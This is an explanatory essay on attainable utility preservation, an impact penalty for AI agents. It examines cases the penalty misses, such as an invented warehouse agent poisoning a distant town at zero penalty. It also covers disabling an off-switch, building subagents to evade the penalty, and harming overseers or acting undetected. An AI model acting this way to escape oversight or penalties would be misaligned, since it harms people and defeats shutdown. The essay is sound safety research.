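# Catastrophic harms that leave an AI agent's own attainable utility unchanged

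## What attainable utility is and how a penalty preserves it

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) is a proposed method for limiting the damage an artificial agent does while carrying out a task. Alex Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, first described it in 2018, writing online as TurnTrout. Under AUP, the agent loses reward whenever an action changes its attainable utility, Turner's term for how well it could pursue a range of other goals. The method relies on damage usually changing this ability. An agent that wrecks its surroundings can usually do less afterwards, and one that takes control of them can usually do more. But an agent may do people enormous harm without changing its own abilities, and then the penalty is zero or close to zero. How this can happen depends on how the penalty is calculated.

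### The problem of side effects

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the underlying problem with a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in the way, the robot will probably knock it over, because going around takes longer and the vase doesn't affect its reward. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment may, in the paper's words, "implicitly express indifference" to all the others, so the agent may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

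The designers could add a penalty for broken vases, but they would then need one for shorted electrical sockets, another for damaged walls, and others with no obvious end. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) similarly notes that rewarding an agent for making a widget in a factory may be easy, while penalising the many things that could go wrong is hard. A general penalty on side effects, meaning changes to the world that the task did not require, would save designers from having to list each one. Amodei and colleagues thought such a penalty worth looking for, partly because side effects are similar across very different tasks. Knocking over furniture, for example, is bad whether the task is painting or cleaning. They also expected side effects to be harmful on average, since the existing state of things may already reflect what people want.

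### States, rewards and values

AUP belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by collecting rewards. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) sets out the standard model in full. At each time step the world is in some state s, which might include the robot's position and whether the vase is whole. The agent takes an action a, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on s and a. A reward function assigns a number r(s, a) to each combination of state and action. The primary goal is the reward function that the designers write for the task itself.

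The agent discounts later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. In an example in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Small differences like this are enough to make a robot break a vase that stands on the shorter route.

Two quantities follow. The optimal value V(s) is the largest discounted total of reward that the agent could expect from state s if it acted as well as possible. The action value Q(s, a) is the total it could expect if it first took action a and acted as well as possible from then on:

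Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state)

An agent's attainable utility for a goal is this quantity computed with that goal's reward function. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, as Chi and colleagues assume, attainable utility cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99.

The last component is the no-op, the action of doing nothing. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define it as an action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step. Amodei and colleagues noted that doing nothing isn't always passive, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops.

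### The penalty

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, assume that the designers supply a set of auxiliary goals alongside the primary goal R. These are further reward functions, possibly random ones, and they serve only as measuring instruments: the agent earns nothing by pursuing them. Writing Qᵢ for the action value under auxiliary goal i, the method consists of three lines:

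Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The first line adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each auxiliary goal, compared with doing nothing. The second adds up what the agent could achieve for those goals if it did nothing now. Dividing the first sum by the second makes the penalty independent of the units chosen for reward. Otherwise, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten would make the penalty ten times as large. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts against the task. Turner and colleagues suggest reading it, loosely, as how strongly the designers suspect that they have specified the primary goal wrongly. An action that leaves the agent unable to achieve anything brings every Qᵢ to zero, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the penalty is λ.

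Suppose a robot is two moves from a door, with a vase on the square between. The direct route breaks the vase, and a detour takes three moves. The primary goal gives 1 point on arrival, and γ is 0.9, so the other goals can be worth at most 10 each. One auxiliary goal gives a point for every step at which the vase is intact, and the other gives a point for every step at which the robot is at the door. If the robot does nothing for one step, it could still keep the vase intact forever (value 10) or be at the door after three steps (0.9³ × 10 = 7.29). If it moves through the vase, the vase goal is worth only the single point from before the vase broke, while the door goal rises to 0.9² × 10 = 8.1.

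| First action | Vase goal | Door goal | Penalty | Penalty / Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Move through the vase | 1 | 8.1 | 9 + 0.81 = 9.81 | 0.57 |
| Start the detour | 10 | 7.29 | 0 | 0 |

With λ at 1, the robot immediately loses 0.57 points for breaking the vase. The remaining moves on either route also carry small penalties, because each brings the robot closer to the door than waiting would. With discounting, the whole trip is worth 0.23 by the direct route and 0.73 by the detour. Without the penalty, the values are 0.90 and 0.81, so the robot breaks the vase.

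This example is an easy case because one of the auxiliary goals is about the vase. Turner and colleagues make the bolder claim that auxiliary goals unrelated to the designers' wishes can provide much of the same protection.

### Why gains count as well as losses

In the table, 0.81 of the penalty comes from the robot getting better at reaching the door. Turner and colleagues admit that penalizing improvements looks odd, since nobody minds an agent becoming better at the right goal, but they do it so that designers who discover a mistake can still stop the agent and rewrite its reward function. Suppose the agent predicts that it will be shut down if it does nothing. A switched-off agent achieves no goals, so its no-op values are low, and hiding in the factory would raise its attainable value for nearly every goal. A penalty on losses alone would not penalize hiding.

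Turner's 2018 post gives a numerical example. A robot has three goals, each worth 1 if the robot is on a particular square, and a human is 95% likely to try to switch it off. Disabling the off-switch raises what the robot can expect to achieve for each goal by 0.95, while shutting itself down lowers it by the remaining 0.05. Turner divides both changes by 0.5, the assumed impact of a trivial act such as making one paperclip, and gets penalties of 1.9 and 0.1. The robot can get at most 1 from its task, so disabling the switch is never worthwhile. The penalty also gives the robot no incentive to shut itself down, because doing so is penalized too.

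A reader of the TurnTrout post objected that a shutdown button might be a supervisor's signal, which the agent should respect, or an obstacle, which it should remove. A penalty on gains treats both cases the same way, and it may push the agent into worse solutions than safety requires. This drawback seems real, because the formula doesn't distinguish gains in ability that threaten people from gains that help them.

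### Why the comparison is with doing nothing at that step

Any measure of change needs a baseline, an imagined course of events to compare with what happens when the agent acts. If the baseline is the world as it was when the agent started, the measure also counts changes the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues describe a sushi restaurant where a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. Eating the dish is an irreversible departure from the starting state, so an agent penalized for such departures has a reason to take the sushi off the belt.

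A second candidate for the baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), methods for avoiding side effects often use this inaction baseline. With it, the agent leaves the sushi alone, but a different problem arises. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the designers reward the agent for rescuing it. The vase is broken in the baseline, so after the rescue the agent is penalized at every step for as long as the vase stays whole. It can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

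AUP therefore uses what Turner and colleagues call the stepwise inaction baseline. At each step the agent compares acting now with doing nothing now, starting from the world as it currently is, whatever the agent did earlier. The rescue is penalized once, when it also earns its reward. Leaving the vase alone afterwards adds no penalty, because doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Turner and colleagues also wanted the baseline to allow for people's responses, so once people react to something the agent did, their reaction is part of the new default.

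Stepwise comparison can badly underestimate slow effects. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives one point for each step that the agent stays switched on, and the agent has two steps in which to disable its off-switch. Disabling it at once secures the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ). But an agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so the value after waiting is nearly as high and the penalty is only 1 point. Comparing disabling the switch with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount factor γ = 0.996 that Turner and colleagues use. To look further ahead, they have the agent use a model of the world to compare acting and then waiting for several steps with waiting the whole time. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a check at one future moment still misses whatever happens after it, so they compare the two futures at every later step.

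Another difficulty has no agreed fix. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, raised it in an interview with Turner, using an example from Krakovna's later work. An agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will now blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. Once the door is open, the baseline of doing nothing leads to a broken vase. Closing the door would preserve the agent's ability to pursue goals that involve the vase. The penalty counts this as a change from the baseline, so it discourages the agent from closing the door. Turner replied that the baseline fails to distinguish wind from people responding to what the agent did, and that he did not yet know how to keep the baseline's benefits without this flaw.

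### The forerunner: relative reachability

AUP grew out of relative reachability, a penalty that Krakovna and colleagues had introduced shortly before. Older safety methods checked whether the agent could still return to a reference state. An agent that has broken one vase already fails this check, so breaking ninety-nine more doesn't change the result. Relative reachability instead measures how much harder the agent has made it to reach each possible state of the world, and averages over all of them. Breaking a hundred vases puts many more states out of reach than breaking one, so the penalty is larger. States that become easier to reach do not affect the penalty.

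Relative reachability is close to a special case of AUP in which the agent has one auxiliary goal per state, with a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise, and the penalty counts only losses in attainable utility. Krakovna and colleagues add the condition that the agent cannot reach the same state twice in one run. AUP allows any reward functions as auxiliary goals. It also needs less computation, because relative reachability involves every pair of states, while AUP only requires the agent to learn one Q function for each auxiliary goal.

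### The hope behind the method

Turner and colleagues think of reward design as a game played in rounds. The designers write a reward function, the agent optimises it, the designers see what went wrong and correct the function, and the agent starts again. Some mistakes do little harm, such as a factory robot going to the wrong place, but others cause damage that remains after the correction, such as wrecked equipment or an injured worker. The designers need the agent to come out of the early rounds still able to pursue the right goal once they manage to write it down.

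They cannot name that goal in advance, but they may not have to. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor, and a broken machine interferes with making any product it could have made. By keeping its options open for arbitrary goals, the agent should tend to keep them open for people's actual goal, without anyone telling it about human values. Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes the larger aim of building capable agents that have limited impact and do not seek power of their own accord, even if nobody has fully solved how to align them with human interests.

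The argument depends on an agent's abilities to achieve different goals being correlated. Turner told Filan on AXRP that he found this plausible because a dead agent can pursue neither of two goals, and a faster one can probably pursue both better. He also said that when he wrote the 2019 paper, he had no formal account of why preserving the ability to achieve random goals should preserve the ability to achieve the right one. The argument also assumes that the agent's ability to achieve the true goal measures what people value. If it does, there is a limit to how much people have lost as long as they can still correct the agent and the agent can still do the right thing. Turner conceded that this ability does not always measure what people value. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), which is about harm to those in an agent's care, notes the same gap, since the futures that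 AUP protects are the agent's own options.

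## When a catastrophe for people changes nothing for the agent

An event can ruin one agent's prospects and leave another's unchanged. Turner illustrates this with the Pebblehoarders, imaginary robots on the planet Pebblia who care only about collections of pebbles. One day all their pebbles turn into obsidian blocks, which they consider worthless. To them this is about as bad as the destruction of the Earth would be to us, but a human visitor to Pebblia might not notice anything wrong.

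### Value impact and objective impact

In *Value Impact*, the post in which the Pebblehoarders appear, Turner also imagines an asteroid striking the Earth. The impact would harm everyone on the planet, including any visiting Pebblehoarder, who could not hoard pebbles after dying. Humans on other planets would feel the loss too, but a Pebblehoarder at home on Pebblia would lose nothing.

Turner uses these cases to divide an event's impact on an agent into two parts. Value impact matters only to agents with particular goals, as the change from pebbles to obsidian does. Objective impact matters to agents with almost any goal, as the asteroid does to those it hits. Many events have both. A promotion, for example, brings money, which is useful for most purposes, and a new position, which matters only to someone who wants it.

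"Objective" here means independent of goals and doesn't imply that everyone is affected. Finding $100 helps the finder, whatever their goals, but makes no difference to the rest of the universe. One reader objected that cash would be useless even to a finder on Pebblia if the locals traded only in pebbles, and Turner agreed that a resource's value depends heavily on context.

Another reader asked whether an event that matters to half of all agents, or a tenth, counts as objective. Turner replied that natural events affect either a very small or a very large share of agents, so the answer should usually be obvious. That seems slightly oversimplified, because a third reader's example, a non-transferable gift voucher for one chain of video-game shops, falls in between.

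For AUP, the share of goals an event affects matters more than how the event is labelled. Suppose an event affects the pursuit of one goal in a hundred, and the designers draw 30 auxiliary goals independently from the same range. The chance that the event affects none of the 30 is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. If the event affects half of all goals, the chance is about one in a billion.

### An exact definition

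To say when a catastrophe escapes the penalty, we need a measure of what people lose. *Attainable Utility Theory*, a companion post, proposes that an event feels like a big deal to us when it changes how well we think we can get what we want. A taxi driver who hears the next address has to change plans completely but is no better or worse off, so on this account the news has no impact. A commenter offered the counterexample of a distant planet blowing up when the joy and suffering on it exactly cancelled out. The commenter thought this news would still feel momentous, even though it changes nobody's prospects. Turner answered that to him it would feel only like learning a new fact. This dispute about how onlookers feel matters less for people who die in a catastrophe, because they lose all ability to get what they want.

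Let H(s, a) stand for how well the people concerned could still get what they value after the agent takes action a in state s. Nobody can calculate H, but it allows a compact definition. An action does unpenalised harm when both of these hold:

H(s, a) is far below H(s, no-op)

|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)| is zero or close to zero for every auxiliary goal i

The values in the second line are the agent's true attainable utilities, which may differ from its estimates. Exact zeros are rare in practice because almost any movement slightly changes what an agent can do next, so it helps to compare the harmful action with a similar harmless one. For example, emptying a drum of poison into a river takes the same movements as emptying a drum of water. If both actions carry the same small penalty, the poison has not increased the penalty.

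Turner's two disasters correspond to two ways of meeting the definition. An agent might destroy something that only people value, such as every family photograph in a city. It is then like a human when pebbles turn to obsidian. Or it might destroy something that everyone in a place needs, while the agent itself is somewhere else. It is then like the Pebblehoarder who stayed at home when the asteroid struck.

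In his 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner had already given a reason to expect few such cases. He argued that if an action is objectively impactful, the reason it matters cannot depend on complicated human values. The reason must be fairly simple and many other goals should share it, so the penalty should be substantial. This argument does not cover value impact. It also does not account for the agent's location. The reason to fear an asteroid is simple and widely shared, but it applies only to agents in the asteroid's path.

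The same post has a theorem about an agent whose auxiliary goals include every computable way of scoring its history of actions and observations. If an action changes how well this agent can pursue its own goal, it must also change how well the agent can pursue at least one other. The agent always controls its own actions, so the change must come from what it can expect to observe, and some other goal will also score those observations highly. Every action that helps with the task therefore carries some penalty. But this penalty reflects the action's usefulness to the agent, so a useful action that kills people need not carry a larger penalty than a useful action that doesn't. Turner noted that the theorem was not enough to show that the penalty is meaningful for every objectively impactful act. The theorem also doesn't cover real agents, which have only a short list of auxiliary goals.

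### A worked example

In an invented example, a warehouse agent has two auxiliary goals: keeping the shelves stocked and keeping the loading bay clear. Each is worth 10 if the agent does nothing now. Its task is to get rid of a drum of solvent. It can empty the drum into the water supply of a distant town that sends the warehouse neither goods nor workers, or it can read a manual on hazardous stock and dispose of the drum safely. From the manual, it would also learn to shelve goods that it now has to turn away, which would raise the value of the first goal to 12.

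| Action | Shelves goal | Loading-bay goal | Penalty | Penalty / Scale | Effect on the town |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Poison the water | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | Thousands die |
| Read the manual | 12 | 10 | 2 | 2/20 = 0.1 | None |

The agent pays for reading and pays nothing for mass poisoning. It might predict every death correctly, and the figures would be the same.

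The example assumes that nobody will trace the poison back to the warehouse. If the agent expects a 5% chance that people will find out and switch it off for good, its attainable utility for both goals falls to 9.5, and the scaled penalty becomes 1/20 = 0.05. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner hoped that this effect would make agents much less likely to do things people might disapprove of. He added that an agent would still do small bad things if it was practically sure that nobody would find out. In the warehouse example, the penalty rises with the chance of detection, but for a given chance it is the same whether one person dies or ten thousand.

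The solvent gives this agent a reason to poison the town. Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, which attributes catastrophe mainly to the pursuit of power, implies that real agents would seldom have such a reason.

### Unpredicted harm, hidden power and small side effects

An agent can also escape a penalty because it wrongly predicts the effects of its action. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that no agent knows exactly how the world works, so it must use its own imperfect model to predict both what its action will do and what would happen otherwise. Suppose the warehouse agent stores two chemicals side by side without knowing that they react. The explosion kills the neighbours and wrecks the warehouse, so the agent's actual ability to stock shelves collapses. A better model would have produced a large penalty in advance, whereas in the poisoning case even a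 perfect model gives a penalty of zero.

In 2018, Turner listed inaccurate models as an open question but leaned towards thinking they were "not very likely" to allow high impact, because an agent with a terrible model would struggle to do anything big unless it started out close to the means of doing so. That is reasonable for an agent that is bad at everything, but less reassuring for one that runs a warehouse well and knows no chemistry. Naiff and Goel add that an agent may have an incentive to alter its own model until it predicts low impact. This problem too would come from an error in the agent's estimates, and correct estimates would remove it.

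A different failure occurs when an agent gains power while keeping its measured ability constant. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes how an agent could do this by building a helper. AUP measures what the agent itself can do. If the agent builds a second machine that shares its aims but acts outside its control, the helper's abilities need not count as the agent's. According to Naiff and Goel's summary of Armstrong's results, helpers can get around a penalty on gains in ability but not a penalty on losses. Naiff and Goel note that an agent could also persuade a human to act for it.

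An agent and its helper together have more power than the agent had alone, and the penalty is low because it measures that power incorrectly. Designers could in principle fix this with a better measure, for example one that counts what the helper can do. But even a perfect measure of the agent's power would not raise the penalty in the case of the poisoned town, because the warehouse agent gained no power, either directly or through anyone else.

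Small side effects may also go unpenalised, but they don't meet the first line of the definition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of an agent that kicks a credit card under a fridge while crossing a room. A method that failed to penalise this would be annoying but tolerable.

Most of the experimental evidence for AUP concerns harms of about this size. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* tested it in SafeLife, a grid game in which the agent earns points for tasks such as removing red cells, while the researchers separately score how much it disturbs patterns of green cells. In the task with randomly spawning cells, the AUP agent caused 39% of the side effects of an agent trained without a penalty and earned 111% of that agent's reward. A single auxiliary goal was enough, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the correlation between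 an agent's abilities to achieve different goals. That explanation is plausible when the agent has to operate among the patterns, but it gives little reason to expect the same protection for a town that has no bearing on what the agent can do.

### Zero penalties and weak ones

A penalty can also fail because it is too small. Suppose a harmful action earns g more task reward than a harmless alternative that incurs no penalty, and the harmful action's scaled penalty is p. The agent avoids the harm only if λ × p is greater than g, so λ must exceed g/p. When the warehouse agent expects a 5% chance of detection, p is 0.05. If poisoning the town earns it an extra 0.02 in task reward, any λ above 0.4 prevents the poisoning. If p is zero, no value of λ is large enough, because λ × p is also zero.

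The penalty can be weak even when designers have thought of the right thing to protect. Suppose they add a goal that rewards the health of the town, and the agent now has 30 auxiliary goals, the default number in the experiments of Turner and colleagues. If each goal is worth 10, the complete loss of this one gives a scaled penalty of only 10/300, or about 0.03, because scaling divides the loss by the total value of all 30 goals. Designers could respond by raising λ, which would not have helped before they added the goal.

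λ can be raised only so far. In most of the small grid worlds that Turner and colleagues tested, the agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, and the run then ends. Finishing incurs a penalty of λ, so the net reward is 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes when λ is above 1. This limit comes from the way these runs end, and other tasks would have other limits. In the test where the agent could irreversibly push a crate into a corner, that side effect began to return when λ was small. The SafeLife experiments used a version of the penalty that averages over goals without dividing by the scale, so their values of λ are not comparable, but the pattern was similar. Raising the final λ from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at still higher values it stopped moving.

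When a harm carries no penalty, raising λ can make matters worse by increasing the penalty on a harmless alternative. In the original warehouse, where nobody will trace the poison, suppose that poisoning the water earns 1 point and that reading the manual and disposing of the drum safely earns 1.05. Ignoring discounting and any other penalties, the safe plan scores 1.05 − 0.1λ, while the poisoning scores 1 whatever λ is. At λ = 0.2, the agent prefers the safe plan, by 1.03 to 1. At 0.67, the default in the grid-world tests, the safe plan scores only 0.98, so the agent poisons the town.

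This affects the usual advice on choosing λ. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering it until the agent does something useful. Naiff and Goel describe the same procedure, starting from a value so high that the agent does almost nothing, but warn that there may be no value at which the agent is both safe and effective. They add that people may not recognise when they have left the safe range, since the agent may foresee long-term effects that they do not. In the warehouse, the procedure fails at its first step. At a very high λ, the penalty for the safe plan far exceeds its reward, but the poisoning still incurs no penalty, so the designers see the agent get rid of the solvent at their most cautious setting.

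## The agent's own ability as a stand-in for people's ability

AUP does not penalize the poisoning of the town because its penalty depends on what the agent can do, while the poisoning harms other people. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner considered defining impact by what humanity can attain, judged that too complicated, and used the agent's attainable utilities "as a proxy". He also said the proxy produced better behaviour. But it protects people only to the extent that the agent's ability rises and falls with theirs.

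Naiff and Goel call a penalty indexical if it measures a change in the world by how much the change affects the agent's own ability to bring things about. AUP and relative reachability are both indexical. A non-indexical penalty compares features of the world itself. In Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein's proposal, for example, the agent tracks billions of measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and avoids moving them from their expected course. If a town's population were one of these measurements, poisoning the town's water would incur a penalty wherever the agent was.

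Someone has to choose the measurements and weigh them against each other. Naiff and Goel repeat an example of Armstrong's in which an agent's activities slightly unbalance the Earth and, over a billion years, shift the orbits of the planets. If the penalty counted displaced mass, the penalty for killing everyone would be trivial by comparison. To avoid that result, designers need to add information about what people value, which Turner hoped to do without.

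### Shah's question

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, put the problem to Turner in an online discussion. His argument runs as follows:

1. An event's impact on someone is the change in that person's attainable utility, as Turner himself holds.
2. To prevent catastrophes by limiting impact, designers should therefore penalise changes in people's attainable utility.
3. The agent's goal differs from people's goal. Otherwise nobody would need a penalty.
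4. AUP limits changes in how well the agent can pursue the agent's goals. Why should that keep people able to pursue theirs?

Shah was discussing the agent-reward version of AUP, which uses the agent's primary goal in place of auxiliary goals. His question applies to the usual version too, because AUP replaces people's goals with other goals and people's ability with the agent's. Better auxiliary goals would help only with the choice of goals. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is for the residents of a town to move about freely, which is exactly what they want. If an agent locks them all indoors and keeps the keys, the residents lose that ability altogether, but the agent can still let them out whenever it likes, so its own ability to achieve the goal falls only by the step or two that unlocking takes.

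Shah also outlined a possible good answer, which is that everyone else might be able to pursue their goals about as well as if the agent didn't exist, as long as the agent's power stays low. A penalty that kept its power low would then protect people indirectly. Shah didn't believe this, unless the penalty was so strong that the agent did nothing. Turner said that AUP discourages the agent from gaining power rather than trying to preserve human values directly, and he expected this to prevent large losses of people's ability to pursue their goals.

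Turner had suggested a similar common factor in 2018. He theorized that the content of the auxiliary goals hardly matters for advanced agents, because power helps achieve almost any goal. This explains well why one agent's abilities to achieve different goals should rise and fall together. It is a weaker reason to expect two agents' abilities to do so, since two agents can have very different amounts of power.

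The more closely the agent's ability followed people's, the more AUP would discourage the agent from helping them, because AUP penalises gains as well as losses. A reader of the 2018 post pointed out that an agent penalised for any change in what people can attain would never help them, since help is a change too. Turner replied that people's approval makes gains and losses unequal. That reply relies on people reacting to what the agent does, which is one of several ways an effect on people can become an effect on the agent.

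### How harm to people can affect the agent

Harm to people can also reduce an agent's own ability, most simply when both depend on the same resources. An agent that blacks out a city to finish a job sooner may lose its own electricity. But an artificial agent needs only electricity, computers and perhaps roads. It doesn't drink, breathe or catch diseases, so poison or smoke can kill people and leave everything it uses intact.

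People can also be a resource for the agent. If the poisoned town had supplied the warehouse, the deaths would have emptied the shelves and lowered the agent's attainable utility for keeping them stocked. This protects people only while the agent depends on them.

Harm may also provoke people into switching the agent off. To see how much this adds to the penalty, suppose that every auxiliary goal is worth the same while the agent is on and nothing once it is off. Let q be the chance that people will switch it off if it does nothing, and q′ the chance after some action that affects the agent in no other way. Then:

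Penalty / Scale = |q′ − q| / (1 − q)

The formula also penalizes the agent for reassuring people, which is a drawback. If q is 0.2 and a considerate act lowers it to 0.1, the scaled penalty is 0.125.

Turner's proposal for "approval incentives" in *Towards a New Impact Measure* avoids this drawback. He suggests that people commit in advance to leaving the agent on until its working period ends, it reports that a failsafe has been triggered, or they see it behave badly. Then q starts near zero and people's reactions can only raise it, so the agent loses by provoking disapproval but has almost nothing to lose by being considerate. Turner thought this would give AUP agents a limited awareness of human values without anyone having to program it.

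He also expected the effect to be strong, partly because the 2018 version divides the penalty by the impact of a trivial act. If that act reduces the agent's ability by a thousandth, a 5% rise in the chance of shutdown has a scaled penalty of 50, compared with 0.05 when designers divide by total attainable utility. This scaling also magnifies the penalty for harmless acts that people slightly dislike. A reader worried that the agent might then be unable to do anything beyond the trivial act, and Turner acknowledged that the method might be too restrictive.

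The larger weakness is that approval incentives depend on what people find out. Another reader observed that the agent would respond to people's actual approval, not the approval they would give if they knew everything. It could cause a disaster without their knowledge unless they had good tools for inspecting its reasoning. Turner's rough intuition was that the incentive would deter the agent even if it had a fairly high chance of going undetected. That is plausible with the 2018 scaling, as long as the agent sees some real chance of discovery. But the incentive doesn't cover harm that people cannot trace, or reactions that would come after the period the agent considers.

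A catastrophe might also kill the people who would have reacted, in which case the penalty on gains matters. If overseers would have switched the agent off with probability q, killing them reduces that chance to zero, and the scaled penalty is q / (1 − q). The penalty is 1 when q is 0.5 and 19 when q is 0.95, so overseers who are likely to intervene have strong protection. When q is 0.02, it is only about 0.02. The advance commitment that strengthens approval incentives lowers q, so it also weakens the overseers' protection. This may overstate the problem, because attainable utility depends on how well the agent could pursue each auxiliary goal if it tried, and overseers might stop it from pursuing some of them. Killing them would then raise its ability by more than the formula implies.

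Counting gains can make AUP penalise the agent for saving people from a danger it didn't cause. If a natural disaster is about to kill the overseers, the agent's no-op values already include its freedom after their deaths. Saving them would leave the agent with lower values than doing nothing, so AUP penalises the rescue. A reader raised this about the 2018 post, and Turner accepted it for disasters on that scale but said he had been thinking of remote, local ones. People with no control over the agent, such as the residents of the poisoned town, avoid this problem, but the penalty on gains doesn't protect them either.

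Even if harming people usually reduces the agent's own ability, the exceptions matter more than their number suggests. Suppose the warehouse agent has 1,000 harmful ways of getting rid of the solvent. In 990 of them it loses ability along with its victims, and in 10 only the victims lose ability. The agent's ability is an excellent guide to theirs across all 1,000, but the penalty deters it only from the 990. If one of the other 10 is cheaper than every harmless plan, the agent will choose it.

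### Five small grid worlds

Most of the evidence that AUP works comes from two sets of experiments. The earlier set, by Turner and colleagues, used five small boards on which the agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Each board has one side effect to avoid:

- **Options:** the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays for good.
- **Damage:** a human paces back and forth across the route.
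- **Correction:** the agent will be switched off after two steps unless it disables the off-switch.
- **Offset:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and should not put it back afterwards.
- **Interference:** a pallet is moving towards a human, and the agent should not block it.

The agent earns 1 point for the task. The researchers also subtract 2 points for the side effect, but only in their own records, so the agent cannot learn from the deduction. In each trial they drew 30 auxiliary goals at random, each of which assigned every possible state of the board a number between 0 and 1. The goals therefore contained no information about which changes were bad. The agent learned its attainable utility for each goal over 6,000 practice runs.

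The full version of AUP used these learned values and a perfect model of the board to plan nine steps ahead. The researchers changed one design choice at a time and compared the results with those of relative reachability and an agent without a penalty.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with one-step comparison, no planning | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
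| AUP penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP with starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP with inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

Correction bears more directly on overseers than the other boards do. The agent penalised only for losing ability disabled its off-switch, which supports penalising gains in ability as well. The agent couldn't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so passing meant leaving the switch alone and never reaching the goal. The board has a switch but no person with reasons for using it, so it doesn't test whether the agent would spare someone who couldn't switch it off.

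Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five boards too if it adopted the stepwise baseline and counted gains, so random goals were not what set AUP apart. The more surprising finding was that AUP needed only five random goals. The researchers reasoned that if an agent's abilities to achieve different goals were unrelated, they would have had to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects".

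A rough calculation helps explain why five random goals were enough. A patient agent's attainable utility for a random goal depends mostly on the highest-scoring state that it can reach and stay in. Suppose that wedging the crate in the corner puts half of these states out of reach. Each goal then has an even chance of losing its best state, and the chance that all five keep theirs is 1 in 32. If the side effect removed only a hundredth of the states, that chance would be about 95%, so the side effect would usually go undetected. The success with five goals is therefore evidence that these side effects were large relative to the board.

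The pacing "human" in Damage is just a block, as Turner explained when a reader asked whether bumping into it raised or lowered the agent's ability. The block disappears on contact, and the agent can then no longer reach any state that contains it. An inanimate object that moved in the same way would have had the same protection, so Damage does not test harm to people.

### SafeLife

Those boards have at most a few dozen states, while the grid game SafeLife has billions. An agent could not feasibly learn its attainable utility there for a goal that assigned a random reward to each state. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli therefore derived the auxiliary goal from the agent's own observations. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded its view, a 25-by-25-cell window centred on itself. A variational autoencoder,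 a type of neural network, then learned to compress each view into a single number from which it could roughly rebuild the view. That number, whose meaning nobody had chosen, became the only auxiliary reward.

The agent spent the next million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward. It then learned the task for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. Some tasks had slightly longer or differently divided schedules. In three of the four tasks, the agent earned points for building grey patterns in marked areas, and in the fourth it removed red cells.

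The researchers scored side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of a run with how they would have been if the level had developed undisturbed. This measure is non-indexical because it depends only on the state of the level. The baseline in the table below is an agent trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but without a penalty.

| Task | AUP's side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | AUP's task reward |
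|---|---|---|
| Building, no spawning cells | 27.8% | Higher |
| Removing red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building, randomly spawning cells | 39% | Higher |

AUP did worst where the level held more green cells. It earned less there than two unpenalised agents, one trained with PPO and one with the older algorithm DQN, and still caused nearly two thirds of PPO's side effects. A much cruder penalty, on every cell that differed from its starting value, prevented more side effects than AUP both in that task and in removing red cells, although the agent earned less reward. But where cells spawned at random, the level kept changing on its own, so the agent with the cruder penalty wandered about and usually earned nothing.

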